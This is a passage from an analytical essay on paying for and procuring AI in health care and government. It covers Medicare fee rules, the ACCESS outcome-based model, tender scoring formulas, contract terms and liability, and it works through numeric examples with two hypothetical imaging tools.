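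Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) calls this arrangement a "holding pen". The list includes varied software, such as programs that analyse retinal images, estimate fracture risk and measure brain scans. CMS considered bundling all of it into the payment for the underlying service, as Zink and colleagues would do where possible, but decided this might interrupt patients' access. It proposed to pay separately for most of the software and leave existing bundles unchanged. It also asked whether to discount the software when a hospital bills for several services at once.

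CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3, 2026. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that the changes hospitals had most opposed survived in a milder form. One dispute was over another kind of neutrality, between places of care. Medicare pays more for some services in a hospital's outpatient department than in a doctor's office, and CMS has been gradually replacing the higher rate with the lower one. For 2027 it proposed doing so for simple imaging at more hospital sites, with expected savings of $260 million. A payer that equalized fees downward in the same way, paying $25 for any reading, would shut out both the human reader and tool B.

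In its 2027 proposal for physicians' fees, CMS asked about AI instead of proposing a policy on it. The question, as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, was "What are the payment implications of including technology in primary care?" CMS separately asked whether to keep relying on the AMA's billing codes and the AMA committee that helps value physicians' work. AHIMA's *CMS CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* adds that CMS invited ideas for replacing fee-for-service in primary care, including paying for outcomes and paying in advance.

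When CMS announced the final version on November 4, it highlighted other changes, such as a 20% cut in payment for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day. None of them sets a price for AI. Later that month, CMS published a roadmap for clinical AI. *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the roadmap as part of the most concrete steps yet towards insurance that covers AI as a form of care, but notes that it's still unclear who would get paid. PHTI's workshop raised the same difficulty, because fee-for-service assumes that a licensed provider delivers the care and sends the bill. If neutrality applied to developers, the maker of tool A could read scans for $40 without a clinic.

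Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Health Tech Investment Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025. It would have Medicare pay hospitals separately for AI-based services that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. These services would stay in the payment groups for new technology for at least five years while CMS gathered data on their costs.

The groups are price bands, so a more expensive tool generally goes into a higher one. As with cost-plus payment, the clinic would not lose money by choosing a more expensive tool, whether that tool was better or worse. Five years is also a long time to keep a software price fixed.

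Those who favour separate payment can cite Pear Therapeutics as an example of what happens without it. According to Abramoff and colleagues, the company, which made software for treating patients, had ample funding, several regulatory approvals and evidence of better results. But insurers didn't pay enough for its products to keep it in business, and it went bankrupt in 2023.

### Overpayment and unnecessary scans

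City Journal's *How Should Medicare Fund AI?* gives an example of the incentive that critics of separate payment fear. Medicare pays a hospital $471 for an outpatient MRI scan and now typically pays another $950 for software that analyses the images. Running the software on one more patient costs almost nothing, so hospitals have a strong reason to use it as often as they can. The article argues that a fixed payment also blocks price competition, even as cheaper substitutes keep appearing. It proposes that Medicare pay only the standard fee for care, whether or not a hospital uses AI. A hospital that found a cheaper tool could then switch at once and keep the difference.

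A flat fee stops the payer from paying twice, but the clinic still earns money on each extra scan. Suppose it starts inviting low-risk people, one in 50 of whom has a condition that a scan would catch. If a missed condition costs a patient $1,000, going unscanned costs these people an average of $20 each. If tool A misreads their scans as often as anyone else's, being scanned costs them $30 each in errors, so they are $10 worse off. The clinic earns $25 from each of them, compared with $10 when it employed a human reader. Any profitable test carries the same risk, as critics of Medicare's former extra payment for computer-aided mammography often point out, but cheap AI increases the margin and removes the limit set by a reader's working hours.

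PHTI makes this argument about fee-for-service in general. Participants in its workshop considered adapting existing codes so that clinicians could bill for supervising AI. That would keep a clinician involved in every case, so clinicians' time would still limit how many patients could be seen. New codes for autonomous AI would remove that limit, but PHTI expects them to strengthen the incentive to bill for more unless the price is low and depends on outcomes.

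The usual solution is to pay a fixed amount for something larger than a scan. Medicare pays hospitals a set amount for most admissions based on the patient's diagnosis, so an extra test during the stay brings in no more money unless an add-on applies. Capitation goes further by fixing the payment per person. If the payer gave the imaging clinic $40,000 a year to look after 1,000 people, the clinic would stop inviting people who didn't need a scan. With tool A, it would save $3,000 by not scanning 200 low-risk people.

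The clinic would also save money by not scanning people who needed a scan, and it would still keep $17 more per scan with tool A than with tool B. For capitation to favour tool B, the clinic would have to bear more than $850 of the $1,000 that an error costs. Much of the harm from a late diagnosis is pain, lost earnings or early death, none of which appears in a provider's accounts. An organisation that pays for all of a patient's treatment would bear more of the cost than an imaging clinic.

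City Journal proposes that organisations of that kind pay for entirely new AI services. Private Medicare plans, which now enrol most people on Medicare, receive a fixed sum for each member and so have a reason to look for the most cost-effective treatment. So far, though, arrangements that reward savings have not led to rapid adoption of technology. PHTI cites a national survey of 276 organisations with contracts as accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of providers that share the savings when their patients' care costs less than a target. Only a third had adopted digital tools for treating opioid addiction, and they used them alongside ordinary care, not in place of it. Yet CMS reports that 75% of the 476 ACOs in its main programme earned a share of savings in 2024. A former ACO executive told PHTI's workshop that clinicians had resisted changing how they worked.

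## Paying for measured results

Unlike outcome-based payment, a flat fee, an add-on for using AI and a fixed sum per patient all stay the same when the imaging clinic misreads a scan, so they leave the clinic better off with tool A.

Suppose the payer keeps the $40 fee but adds t dollars for each error fewer than a human reader would make (2% of scans) and subtracts t dollars for each error more. Tool A makes one more error per 100 scans than the human reader, and tool B makes one fewer. The clinic's margin per scan is therefore $25 − t/100 with tool A, $8 + t/100 with tool B, and still $10 with the human reader.

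| Payment per error (t) | Human reader | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $25 | $8 |
| $500 | $10 | $20 | $13 |
| $850 | $10 | $16.50 | $16.50 |
| $900 | $10 | $16 | $17 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $15 | $18 |

The clinic earns the same from either tool when t is $850, the extra cost of tool B for each additional error it avoids. If the payer sets t at $1,000, the full harm of an error, the clinic ranks all options as society would, including tools that haven't been built yet. Under the flat fee, the clinic would have bought the $29 tool with a 3% error rate. That tool now earns the clinic only $1 a scan, so the clinic keeps the human reader.

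Better readings needn't cost the payer much. At t = $900 the payer spends $49 on each scan that tool B reads, but it can lower the base fee without changing how the options rank for the clinic, because the cut reduces every margin by the same amount. With a base fee of $33, tool B earns the clinic $10 per scan, tool A earns it $9, and the payer spends $42 when tool B is used. That is $2 more than it used to pay for a human reading, and patients face half as many errors.

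An incentive with t set too low can be worse than ineffective. At $500, the clinic still buys tool A, and on every scan the payer collects a $5 discount while patients bear an extra $10 of harm. A payer that finds only half of the errors would have to set t above $1,700 to get the same effect as one that finds them all, and earlier pay-for-performance schemes often struggled to find errors.

### How a higher fee can lower quality

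The two tools in the example have fixed error rates, but a real developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, and the way payers pay clinics affects that decision. *Provider Payment Models for Transformative Technologies in Healthcare* (Adida and Dai, 2026) analyzes this effect in a model with three players who move in turn.

The payer first announces a payment rule. The developer then sets the technology's quality, q, and a price per use, p. Quality costs the developer cq², so each additional unit of quality costs more than the last. Finally, the provider decides which patients to treat with the technology and how much effort to put into their care. Patients are spread evenly from the simplest case (x = 0) to the most complex (x = 1), and the technology's benefit is proportional to qx. For example, a good surgical robot helps a great deal in a delicate cancer operation and hardly at all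 in a routine one.

In simplified notation, let V be what a unit of quality is worth to the provider in the most complex case. V includes the provider's own savings, such as those from shorter hospital stays, and the value it places on the patient's benefit. Let A be the fee minus the provider's other net costs of using the technology. The provider uses the technology on a patient whenever A + Vqx is at least p.

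The developer must therefore set a price that suits the simplest case it wants to reach. To reach a share u of patients, it has to satisfy the provider about the patient at x = 1 − u, so the highest price it can charge is A + Vq(1 − u). Its profit is

u × [A + Vq(1 − u)] − cq²

and the most profitable quality for a given u is

q = V × u(1 − u) / 2c

The term u(1 − u) is largest when the provider treats half of the patients with the technology. A higher fee leads the provider to use it on simpler cases too, and once more than half of patients are treated, the developer's price depends on a marginal patient for whom quality matters less and less. Spence's phone company likewise responds to the marginal customer and neglects the average one. If the fee is high enough, the developer stops investing and sells a technology that is used on every patient but has no quality advantage.

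The table works this out for V = $80 and c = $10.

| Fee minus provider's costs (A) | Share of patients treated | Quality (q) | Developer's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$15 | 40% | 0.96 | $31 |
| $0 | 50% | 1.00 | $40 |
| $15 | 60% | 0.96 | $46 |
| $23 | 66% | 0.90 | $47 |
| $24 | 100% | 0 | $24 |

Raising the fee improves quality up to the break-even point. Beyond that point, a higher fee gets the technology to more people but lowers its quality, and the developer takes part of the increase through its price. PHTI's suggestion to start with generous rates to encourage adoption is therefore risky if the rates pay only for use.

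In Adida and Dai's model, a dollar saved on staff counts the same as an extra dollar in fees. They assume that the technology adds to the provider's running costs, as surgical robots do, but their algebra suggests the problem may be worse for AI that replaces labour. A clinic will buy a tool that saves enough wages almost regardless of its accuracy, so the tool's developer has little reason to improve it.

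### Rewarding the technology or the benefit

A payer who wants to reward value can measure and pay for either the benefit each patient gets or the quality of the technology the provider used.

A benefit bonus pays the provider more when the patient gains more, and patients with complex cases gain the most. In the formulas above, the bonus increases V. Quality rises, but the developer still has to choose between a good product for some patients and a worthless one for all. Even the best-designed benefit bonus can sustain a product of some quality for only two thirds of patients.

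A quality bonus pays the provider the same g dollars per unit of quality for every patient, so better technology earns the provider more even on the simplest case. If the provider treats everyone, the developer can charge A + gq, and its profit is highest at a quality of g/2c. With c = $10 and g = $50, quality is 2.5 and every patient is treated, whereas no flat fee in the table raised quality above 1.

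The best value of g is what a unit of quality is worth to the average patient. If it is worth $100 in the most complex case and nothing in the simplest, the average is $50. Spence's regulator also needed to know this average. If the base fee is too low, the developer would rather charge more and sell only for complex cases. In this example, the fee has to exceed the provider's costs by more than $75.

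The benefit bonus does better than the quality bonus only when treating simple cases costs clearly more than it is worth, so that some patients are better off without the technology, and the provider also cares little about patients' benefit. In that situation, a quality bonus tends to get everyone treated, including people who shouldn't be, while a benefit bonus concentrates use on the cases that justify it.

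In Adida and Dai's example of robotic surgery for a type of throat cancer, the best quality bonus produced about 35% more value than the best benefit bonus, or roughly $4,500 per patient. They extend the conclusion to AI diagnostics by analogy, assuming that the payer can verify quality through things like certified training, software versions and service levels. However, a tool's error rate at a particular clinic is harder to certify than its version number. They also treat payments as only transfers, so they don't count it as a loss that the developer captures the whole quality bonus through its price when everyone is treated. That would matter to a payer with a fixed budget, although in the surgery example the quality bonus also cost the payer less than the benefit bonus did.

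In the imaging clinic example, the payer would base the quality bonus on the tool's proven accuracy instead of counting each clinic's errors. It would add $9 to the fee for a tool shown to misread 1% of scans and subtract $9 for one that misreads 3%. The clinic's average margins would be the same as with t at $900, so it would choose tool B.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare is testing payment for patients' results. Its ten-year ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which started on July 5, 2026, pays organisations a yearly amount to manage a chronic condition with whatever mix of clinicians, devices and software they choose. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the rates through 2027.

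| Track | Conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic | High blood pressure, or two or more of abnormal cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Heart, kidney and metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, diseased arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety | $180 | $90 |

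Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient owes the rest, though an organisation can waive the patient's share for everyone. CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* lists the patient's cost as $0 to $7 a month for each track.

Half of Medicare's share of the payment depends on results. In the $360 track, Medicare's share is $288. It pays $24 a month for six months and withholds the other $144 until the year is over. An organisation gets all of the withheld money if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them. Below that, CMS cuts the withheld money proportionally, so an organisation with 30% of its patients on target gets 60% of it, according to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026). CMS can also deduct up to a quarter of the payment if more than a tenth of the patients get similar care from somebody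 else, but it applies only the larger of the two cuts.

The targets depend on where each patient starts. Someone whose systolic blood pressure is 160 has to get it down to 145, and someone at 140 has to get below 130. CMS says this makes organisations less likely to avoid very sick patients. It also pays only the lower follow-on rate for people who already meet all their targets when they join, and counts patients who drop out of contact as failures. But a patient who starts at 131 needs to lose only two points to count as a success for blood pressure. In the pain and depression tracks, an organisation can report success as early as six months in, and a later relapse doesn't cancel it.

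The FDA is also relaxing its rules for some of the devices. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot in which organisations can use certain devices that would normally need FDA authorisation first, if the manufacturer has a plan to limit risks and collects data on how the devices perform. The FDA intended to choose about 40, according to Fierce Healthcare. Payers and regulators will learn about the quality of these devices partly from the patients in the programme.

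*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS had accepted 160 organisations into the model by September. They include the mental health app Headspace, the weight-loss companies Noom and Weight Watchers, the device maker Withings and Doctronic, which offers an AI doctor. Most of the first 150 had never served Medicare patients. Three large digital health companies, Omada Health, Hinge Health and Sword Health, stayed out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*. Omada's president, Wei-Li Shao, said he supported the idea but that the rates did not cover the cost of high-quality care for Medicare patients.

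PHTI notes that the model suits hospitals and ordinary practices poorly because participants cannot bill Medicare for anything else they do for their ACCESS patients. A patient's own doctor can earn about $30 for reviewing a participating organisation's updates, up to roughly $100 a year for each track. That yearly maximum is more than half of what the organisation can earn for treating a patient's depression in the first year.

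### Why low rates reward cutting labour

CMS chose rates that push participants to use technology. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS Innovation Center, said at the September launch event that the rates require organisations to use technology efficiently, according to Payerchin. Brandon Ballinger, whose start-up Empirical Health is taking part, told Fierce Healthcare that at these rates "you have to use software, not just headcount."

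Three made-up programmes in the $360 track show how this works. All three collect the patient's $72 share.

| Programme | Cost per patient | Patients who meet all targets | Revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software | $100 | 20% | $274 | $174 |
| Software and some nursing | $200 | 50% | $360 | $160 |
| Mostly nursing | $400 | 80% | $360 | −$40 |

The most profitable programme is the one that helps the fewest patients. It forfeits 60% of the withheld money, but that is only $86 per patient, and it spends $100 less per patient than the programme that adds some nurses. ACCESS pays an organisation $288 for each extra patient who meets the targets until half of its patients do, and nothing after that. Adding the nurses costs $333 per extra success, so by the same test as the $850 in the imaging example, the payment is too low to make them worthwhile.

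If CMS doubled the rate, the mostly-software programme would earn $447 per patient and the one with some nursing $520, because the amount at stake would double while the nurses' wages stayed the same. The mostly-nursing programme, at $320, still wouldn't be the best choice, because CMS pays nothing for getting from 50% to 80%. CMS plans to raise the 50% threshold as organisations spend more years in the model, but the threshold will stay at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

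If software gets as many patients to their targets as nurses do, cutting labour leaves patients no worse off and Medicare can afford to treat more of them. Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer, told Fierce Healthcare that AI agents could contact almost every patient with uncontrolled blood pressure, while care managers used to reach only those at high risk. In the same article, Ashul Govil, medical director of a participating company, said most of the chosen companies had never really delivered care or shown results for patients.

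Public reporting might provide some of the incentive to improve quality that the payments don't. CMS plans a public directory showing each organisation's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were, so that patients and doctors can pick the better ones. An organisation that got 80% of its patients to target could then attract more of them, though at these rates it would have to bring its costs down first. CMS can also remove organisations whose results are poor.

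### What ACCESS has shown so far

ACCESS has not produced outcome data yet. Organisations have been sending CMS quarterly readings, but these don't affect payment. The first patients joined in July 2026, and under the reporting rules the earliest results that count towards payment will arrive in January 2027, for pain, depression and anxiety. Final results for the first heart and diabetes patients could arrive as late as September 2027.

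ACCESS's eventual results should be easier to interpret than those of most payment reforms, because CMS may randomly assign a small share of the people who try to join to a control group that gets ordinary Medicare. CMS can make ACCESS permanent if it improves care without raising costs, or if it cuts costs without harming care. Under the second test, Medicare could keep a programme that saved money but made nobody healthier.

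CMS is expanding the ACCESS model before the evidence is in. In September 2026 it announced four more tracks, doubling the total to eight, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). The new tracks start on April 1, 2027, along with a follow-on period for chronic pain. By late November CMS was writing to people on Medicare to explain the model, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from NCPA, an association of community pharmacists. Insurers covering 165 million people have promised to adopt similar payments, by 2028 according to PHTI.

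Even if paying for measured results works in some areas of care, it will not work in all of them. PHTI points out that it requires an outcome, such as blood pressure, that a payer can measure and trace to a particular treatment. In general primary care, it is difficult to trace an outcome to one treatment or provider because patients have several conditions and see several providers.

### Germany's rule for health apps

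*Valuing diagnostic AI* explains that Germany's ordinary fee schedules have no general way to pay for results that AI generates. Doctors can, however, prescribe approved health apps, and the public health insurers then pay the developer. Starting in 2026, the country's Digital Act of 2024 requires at least 20% of the price negotiated between the developer and the insurers to depend on the app's performance. ACCESS puts a larger share at risk, 40% of the total amount including the patient's part, and it pays the organisation providing the care, which then decides what software to buy.

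Neither share would be enough to make the imaging clinic choose tool B. Twenty per cent of its $40 fee is $8, and 40% is $16. Even if the clinic lost all of that money with tool A and none of it with tool B, it would still earn more with tool A, because tool A's advantage is $17. For a German app developer, a fifth of the price can be a strong reason to improve an app that many people use, because a better app may cost a lot to develop but serving each extra patient costs little.

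## Scoring quality when governments buy AI

A government agency that buys AI for its own work can invite bids, compare the tools and sign a contract for the more accurate one, so it doesn't have to steer anyone else's choice with fees. The payer in the clinic example could do this too, by buying readings directly from the two developers. It would then have to decide how much extra to pay for accuracy, and make sure it keeps getting that accuracy after signing, when the developer earns more by spending less.

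### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models what happens after a government signs a contract, with privately run prisons as its main case. The government can specify some of what it wants from a prison, but it cannot foresee every way of saving money, so a contractor can make cuts that the contract doesn't rule out, such as hiring cheaper guards. The quality lost this way is non-contractible, meaning that both sides can see the loss but neither could prove it to a court.

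In the model, whoever runs the service can put effort e into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e) and destroys quality worth b(e) to the public, and each unit of effort costs 1. Cutting is worthwhile for society until the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the quality it destroys, only just covers the cost of the effort:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor keeps the saving and bears none of the lost quality, so it carries on until

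c′(e) = 1

Because each further saving is harder to find, the contractor always cuts too much. A public manager needs the government's approval for any change, so the lost quality counts. But the manager gets at most half of what the change is worth, and less if somebody else could take over the job, so managers cut too little.

Suppose e units of effort save 12√e thousand dollars, and each unit destroys $1,000 worth of quality. The manager in the table is irreplaceable and gets the full half.

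| | Effort | Saving | Quality lost | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 9 | $36,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Contractor | 36 | $72,000 | $36,000 | $0 |
| Public manager | 4 | $24,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

The contractor saves three times as much as the manager, but society gains nothing from it. If each unit of effort reduced quality by only $100, the contractor would produce a net gain of $32,400 and the manager $25,300, so the government should buy from the contractor.

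Buying is also better when there is little cost to cut and public managers have weak reasons to improve anything. A contractor that thinks of an improvement can bargain for a higher price, although the government will share the gain. Keeping the work in-house is better when the damage to quality from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings, provided that improvements matter little or public managers have as much reason to seek them as contractors do. In the model, contractors are always cheaper, but their quality can be higher or lower. Competition strengthens the case for buying if the people served can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues thought this condition was plausible for schools but probably did not hold for health.

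All of this assumes that officials want what the public wants. Hart and colleagues add that a corrupt politician would contract out too much, because a private owner can pay a larger bribe, while a politician who trades public jobs for votes would contract out too little. An agency intent on saving money can also cause harm on its own, as an Australian agency did with Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded welfare repayments many people did not owe.

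Ownership matters in the model because the owner approves changes. An agency that rents software can keep part of that power through its contract. Suppose it buys tool B for $35 a scan, and the developer later swaps in a smaller AI model that costs $15 to run and misreads 3% of scans. The developer's margin rises from $3 to $20 a scan, while the agency still pays $35 but gets the accuracy of tool A. The developer can't do this if the contract requires the agency to approve each new version and somebody tests it before approval.

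### How the formula picks the winner

In a typical tender, the buyer gives each bid points for price and for quality and adds them up using weights announced in advance. Suppose tool A's developer bids $18 a scan and tool B's bids $35. The buyer scores price as the lowest price divided by the bidder's price, and quality as the lowest error rate divided by the bidder's error rate. Tool A then gets all the points for price and a third of the points for quality, while tool B gets 51% of the points for price and all the points for quality.

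| Scoring rule | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Price 70%, error rate 30% | **80.0** | 66.0 |
| Price 60%, error rate 40% | **73.3** | 70.9 |
| Price 50%, error rate 50% | 66.7 | **75.7** |
| Price 50%, share of scans read correctly 50% | **99.0** | 75.7 |

Tool B wins if price counts for less than about 58% of the score. In the last row, the buyer keeps the equal weights but scores the share of scans each tool reads correctly (97% and 99%) instead of the share it misreads (3% and 1%). The two tools then look almost identical on quality, and tool B wins only if price counts for less than 4%.

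The price formula also matters. Some buyers deduct price points according to how far a bid exceeds the lowest one. Tool B's bid is 94% above tool A's, so it would keep only 6% of the price points. If price and quality had equal weight and quality were scored on error rates, tool B would lose by 66.7 to 52.8.

A bid with no chance of winning can change the result. With price weighted at 60%, tool A beats tool B. Suppose a third developer then offers a tool for $16 that misreads 10% of scans. It comes last with 64.0 points, but it sets a new lowest price, which lowers tool A's score more than tool B's. Tool B now wins 67.4 to 66.7.

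A buyer can avoid these accidents by scoring in dollars. If an error costs a patient $1,000, the buyer adds $30 to tool A's price and $10 to tool B's for expected errors, and tool B wins at $45 against $48. A third bid can't change how the two compare. Scoring in points also involves a judgement about what an error costs, but scoring in dollars lets anybody see it. If the agency's figure is below $850, it should buy tool A and say so.

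### How often price decides

European governments spend about 15% of GDP on purchases, and many of them still buy on price alone. *EU public procurement legislation* (Ashton and Karamfilova, 2026), a paper by European Parliament researchers, cites the EU's auditors' finding that in 2021 the lowest bid decided more than 80% of awards in eight member states. The share of awards for the "most economically advantageous tender", which roughly means those scored on more than price, fell from 70% in 2006–2010 to 63% in 2017–2024, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025). The Commission attributes the fall to a change in what governments were buying. Larger contracts are more likely to include criteria other than price.

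In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the current procurement directives with a single Public Procurement Act. Under the proposal, according to its *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, quality would normally count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could still use price alone where the specification is enough to secure quality. Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026), written about a draft, reports that the Commission's internal review board criticised the minimum in April and approved it in June only "with reservations". The law firm expects the minimum to affect mainly small purchases, because large ones usually score quality already.

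In the imaging example, a 30% minimum weight for quality would not be enough for tool B to win the contract. A 50% minimum would be enough, but it applies to labour-intensive contracts, and a software contract probably wouldn't count as one. An agency that switched from human readers to AI could therefore have a lower minimum for quality just as accuracy became harder to see.

In the proposal, quality also covers environmental and social factors, innovation, security, resilience and European preference, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. If accuracy were worth only 20 of the 50 quality points and the two tools tied on the other 30, tool A would win by 86.7 to 75.7.

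Under Britain's *Procurement Act 2023*, which took effect in February 2025, a public buyer awards a contract to the "most advantageous tender", the one that meets its requirements and does best on its award criteria. The government's *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts* explains that this replaced the test of the most *economically* advantageous tender. Dropping "economically" makes it clearer that price need not dominate, but buyers still choose the weights, with no set minimum for quality.

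England's health service spends around £10 billion a year on medical technology and has bought it mainly on cost, according to Digital Health's *NHS value-based procurement pilots launched for MedTech* (2026). After pilots at 13 hospital trusts, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Value based procurement national standard guidance for medical technology* (2026) gave buyers standard questions and scoring criteria that cover patients' outcomes and the cost of the whole course of treatment. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the guidance includes AI products and makes some weightings mandatory. When a misread scan leads to late treatment, the health service pays for that treatment, so counting the whole course of treatment includes part of the harm in the price comparison.

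American federal agencies have no required scoring weights for buying AI. Their main guidance is a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), M-25-22, which the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) still listed in May 2026. The memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to test the tools on offer as far as practicable before choosing. An agency could test both imaging tools thoroughly, find that tool B makes a third as many errors as tool A, and still buy tool A.

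### Whether scoring quality improves results

The best evidence comes from purchases unrelated to AI. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari, 2011) studies California highway contracts, some of which the state awarded on a score combining the price with the number of days the work would take. Contractors finished those jobs 30–40% faster than comparable jobs, and the gain to commuters exceeded the extra cost. The state also rewarded or penalised contractors based on how many days they actually took, so a bidder gained little from promising an unrealistic date.

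*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studies a large Italian utility that announced it would score contractors on their record in earlier audits as well as on price. Compliance with the audited requirements rose from about 25% to more than 80%, without a significant rise in prices. Scoring past work partly solves the problem in the model of Hart and colleagues, because a contractor that cuts corners is less likely to win future contracts.

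AI developers would respond to the same threat, but their records are less useful to a buyer, because new firms have none and last year's model's error rate is a weak guide to this year's. European data add little evidence about scoring because, according to the Commission's evaluation, many governments publish less about their award criteria and price weights than they used to.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

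In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with IBM to modernise applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Call centres, online forms and scanned documents replaced much of the work of local caseworkers. This was an older kind of automation than AI, but the state bought it for the same reasons governments now have for buying AI.

*Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, describes a contract whose key performance indicators included how quickly the call centres responded but not whether eligibility decisions were right. Staff could close a case because the applicant had "failed to cooperate", which might mean a missing signature or a missed phone call.

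The error rate in the state's food-stamp decisions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, mostly because the system turned down people who qualified. This is stronger evidence of harm than the number of denied applications. Eubanks reports that the state denied more than a million applications from 2006 to 2008, 54% more than in the three years before, but that count overstates the harm because, as IBM later pointed out, the recession was bringing in more applicants.

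Indiana could have tied payment to accuracy, because federal rules already required states to recheck a sample of their food-stamp decisions. Losing a caseworker who knew the family and would phone about a missing form is closer to the non-contractible loss of quality that Hart and colleagues had in mind.

Indiana cancelled the contract in October 2009 and went back to more face-to-face help, and the state and IBM sued each other. In 2012 a trial judge found no material breach and awarded IBM about $52 million. In 2016 the state's supreme court looked at the contract as a whole and overturned the finding on breach. In 2019, nearly ten years after the cancellation, it upheld a result that left IBM owing Indiana about $78 million. The applicants were not parties to the case.

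### Trying, checking and leaving

A trial purchase lets the agency measure accuracy before it commits, but the trial has to be large enough. If imaging tool A makes three errors per 100 scans on average and tool B makes one, tool A would still match or beat tool B by luck in more than one in five trials of 100 scans each, assuming the errors are independent. With 1,000 scans each, that would happen in about one in 1,000 trials. The trial also requires knowing the correct answer for every scan. Under M-25-22, the agency must use its own data for independent evaluations, and the data should resemble real cases and be kept from the vendor, so that nobody can tune a tool to the test.

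Under the memo, contracts must also let the agency monitor the tool regularly after signing, for example every three or six months, and must not stop officials from sharing test results within government. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version. It also encourages paying for performance, but tells agencies to first consider whether the measures match the results they want and can adequately capture the system's baseline performance.

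In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, added contract terms of its own. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially worsens the model's performance. This requirement would catch the swapped version of tool B if the developer admitted the change was material.

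GSA also found some qualities hard to put in a contract. Its earlier drafts required "unbiased AI principles", which an executive order imposes on federal AI purchases. After objections, GSA removed most of that language and asked instead for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes show how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people.

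Both sets of rules have a gap in contracted services, which is where Indiana had its trouble. The GSA clause normally applies when the government buys AI, but not when a contractor uses AI internally to deliver a service. M-25-22 similarly leaves out AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally. An agency that buys tool A gets the right to test it, but an agency that buys scan readings from a clinic may not learn that the clinic uses tool A unless the agency asks.

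The right to test a tool is worth little if the agency can't afford to leave the contract. M-25-22 requires terms against lock-in, such as the right to take data and models to another vendor, and advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a tool. If the government ends a contract for cause, the GSA clause caps what the contractor pays towards decommissioning costs at 25% of the order, which is $8,750 on an order for 1,000 scans at $35. The developer that secretly swapped tool B for the cheaper model would have gained up to $17,000, so the agency would need other remedies, such as damages, to make the swap unprofitable.

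Stricter terms can also drive bidders away. Ross Nodurft, head of the industry group Alliance for Digital Innovation, told Will that parts of the GSA clause could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government. The average European tender already attracts only 3.4 bids, down from 5.4 in 2006–2010. The European Commission estimates that each additional bid lowers the price by 2.5%.

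Small agencies have the most trouble paying to test AI before they buy it. The average European procurement procedure costs about €43,200 and takes the buyer 20 working days, before any substantial testing of AI. Suppose experts charge $100 a scan to establish the right answers for a 1,000-scan trial, which brings the cost to $100,000. If choosing tool B over tool A is worth $3 a scan to society, the trial pays for itself only after about 33,000 scans. A county hospital that reads 2,000 scans a year would need more than 16 years, and both tools would be replaced long before then.

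A national body could run the trial once and give every buyer the result. England's standard questions for medical technology are a step in that direction, although a hospital still has to score the answers. In the United States, M-25-22 requires GSA to build an online library of purchasing tools and negotiated prices. Only agencies in the federal executive branch can use it, though, and most benefit offices and public hospitals belong to states, counties and cities.

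## Making those who build and use AI pay for its errors

A county hospital that can't afford to test AI tools might still choose carefully if it had to pay for their mistakes. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, moves the cost of errors from patients to whoever the law holds responsible. Nobody has to measure a tool's error rate beforehand, because each injured patient brings evidence of one error. But compensation comes only after someone is hurt and makes a claim.

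The table shows the imaging clinic's margin per scan at a $40 fee, depending on how much of the $1,000 harm per error the clinic has to pay for.

| What the clinic pays for | Human reader | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $25 | $8 |
| All the harm | –$10 | –$5 | –$2 |
| Half the harm | $0 | $10 | $3 |
| All the harm from AI errors, none from human errors | $10 | –$5 | –$2 |

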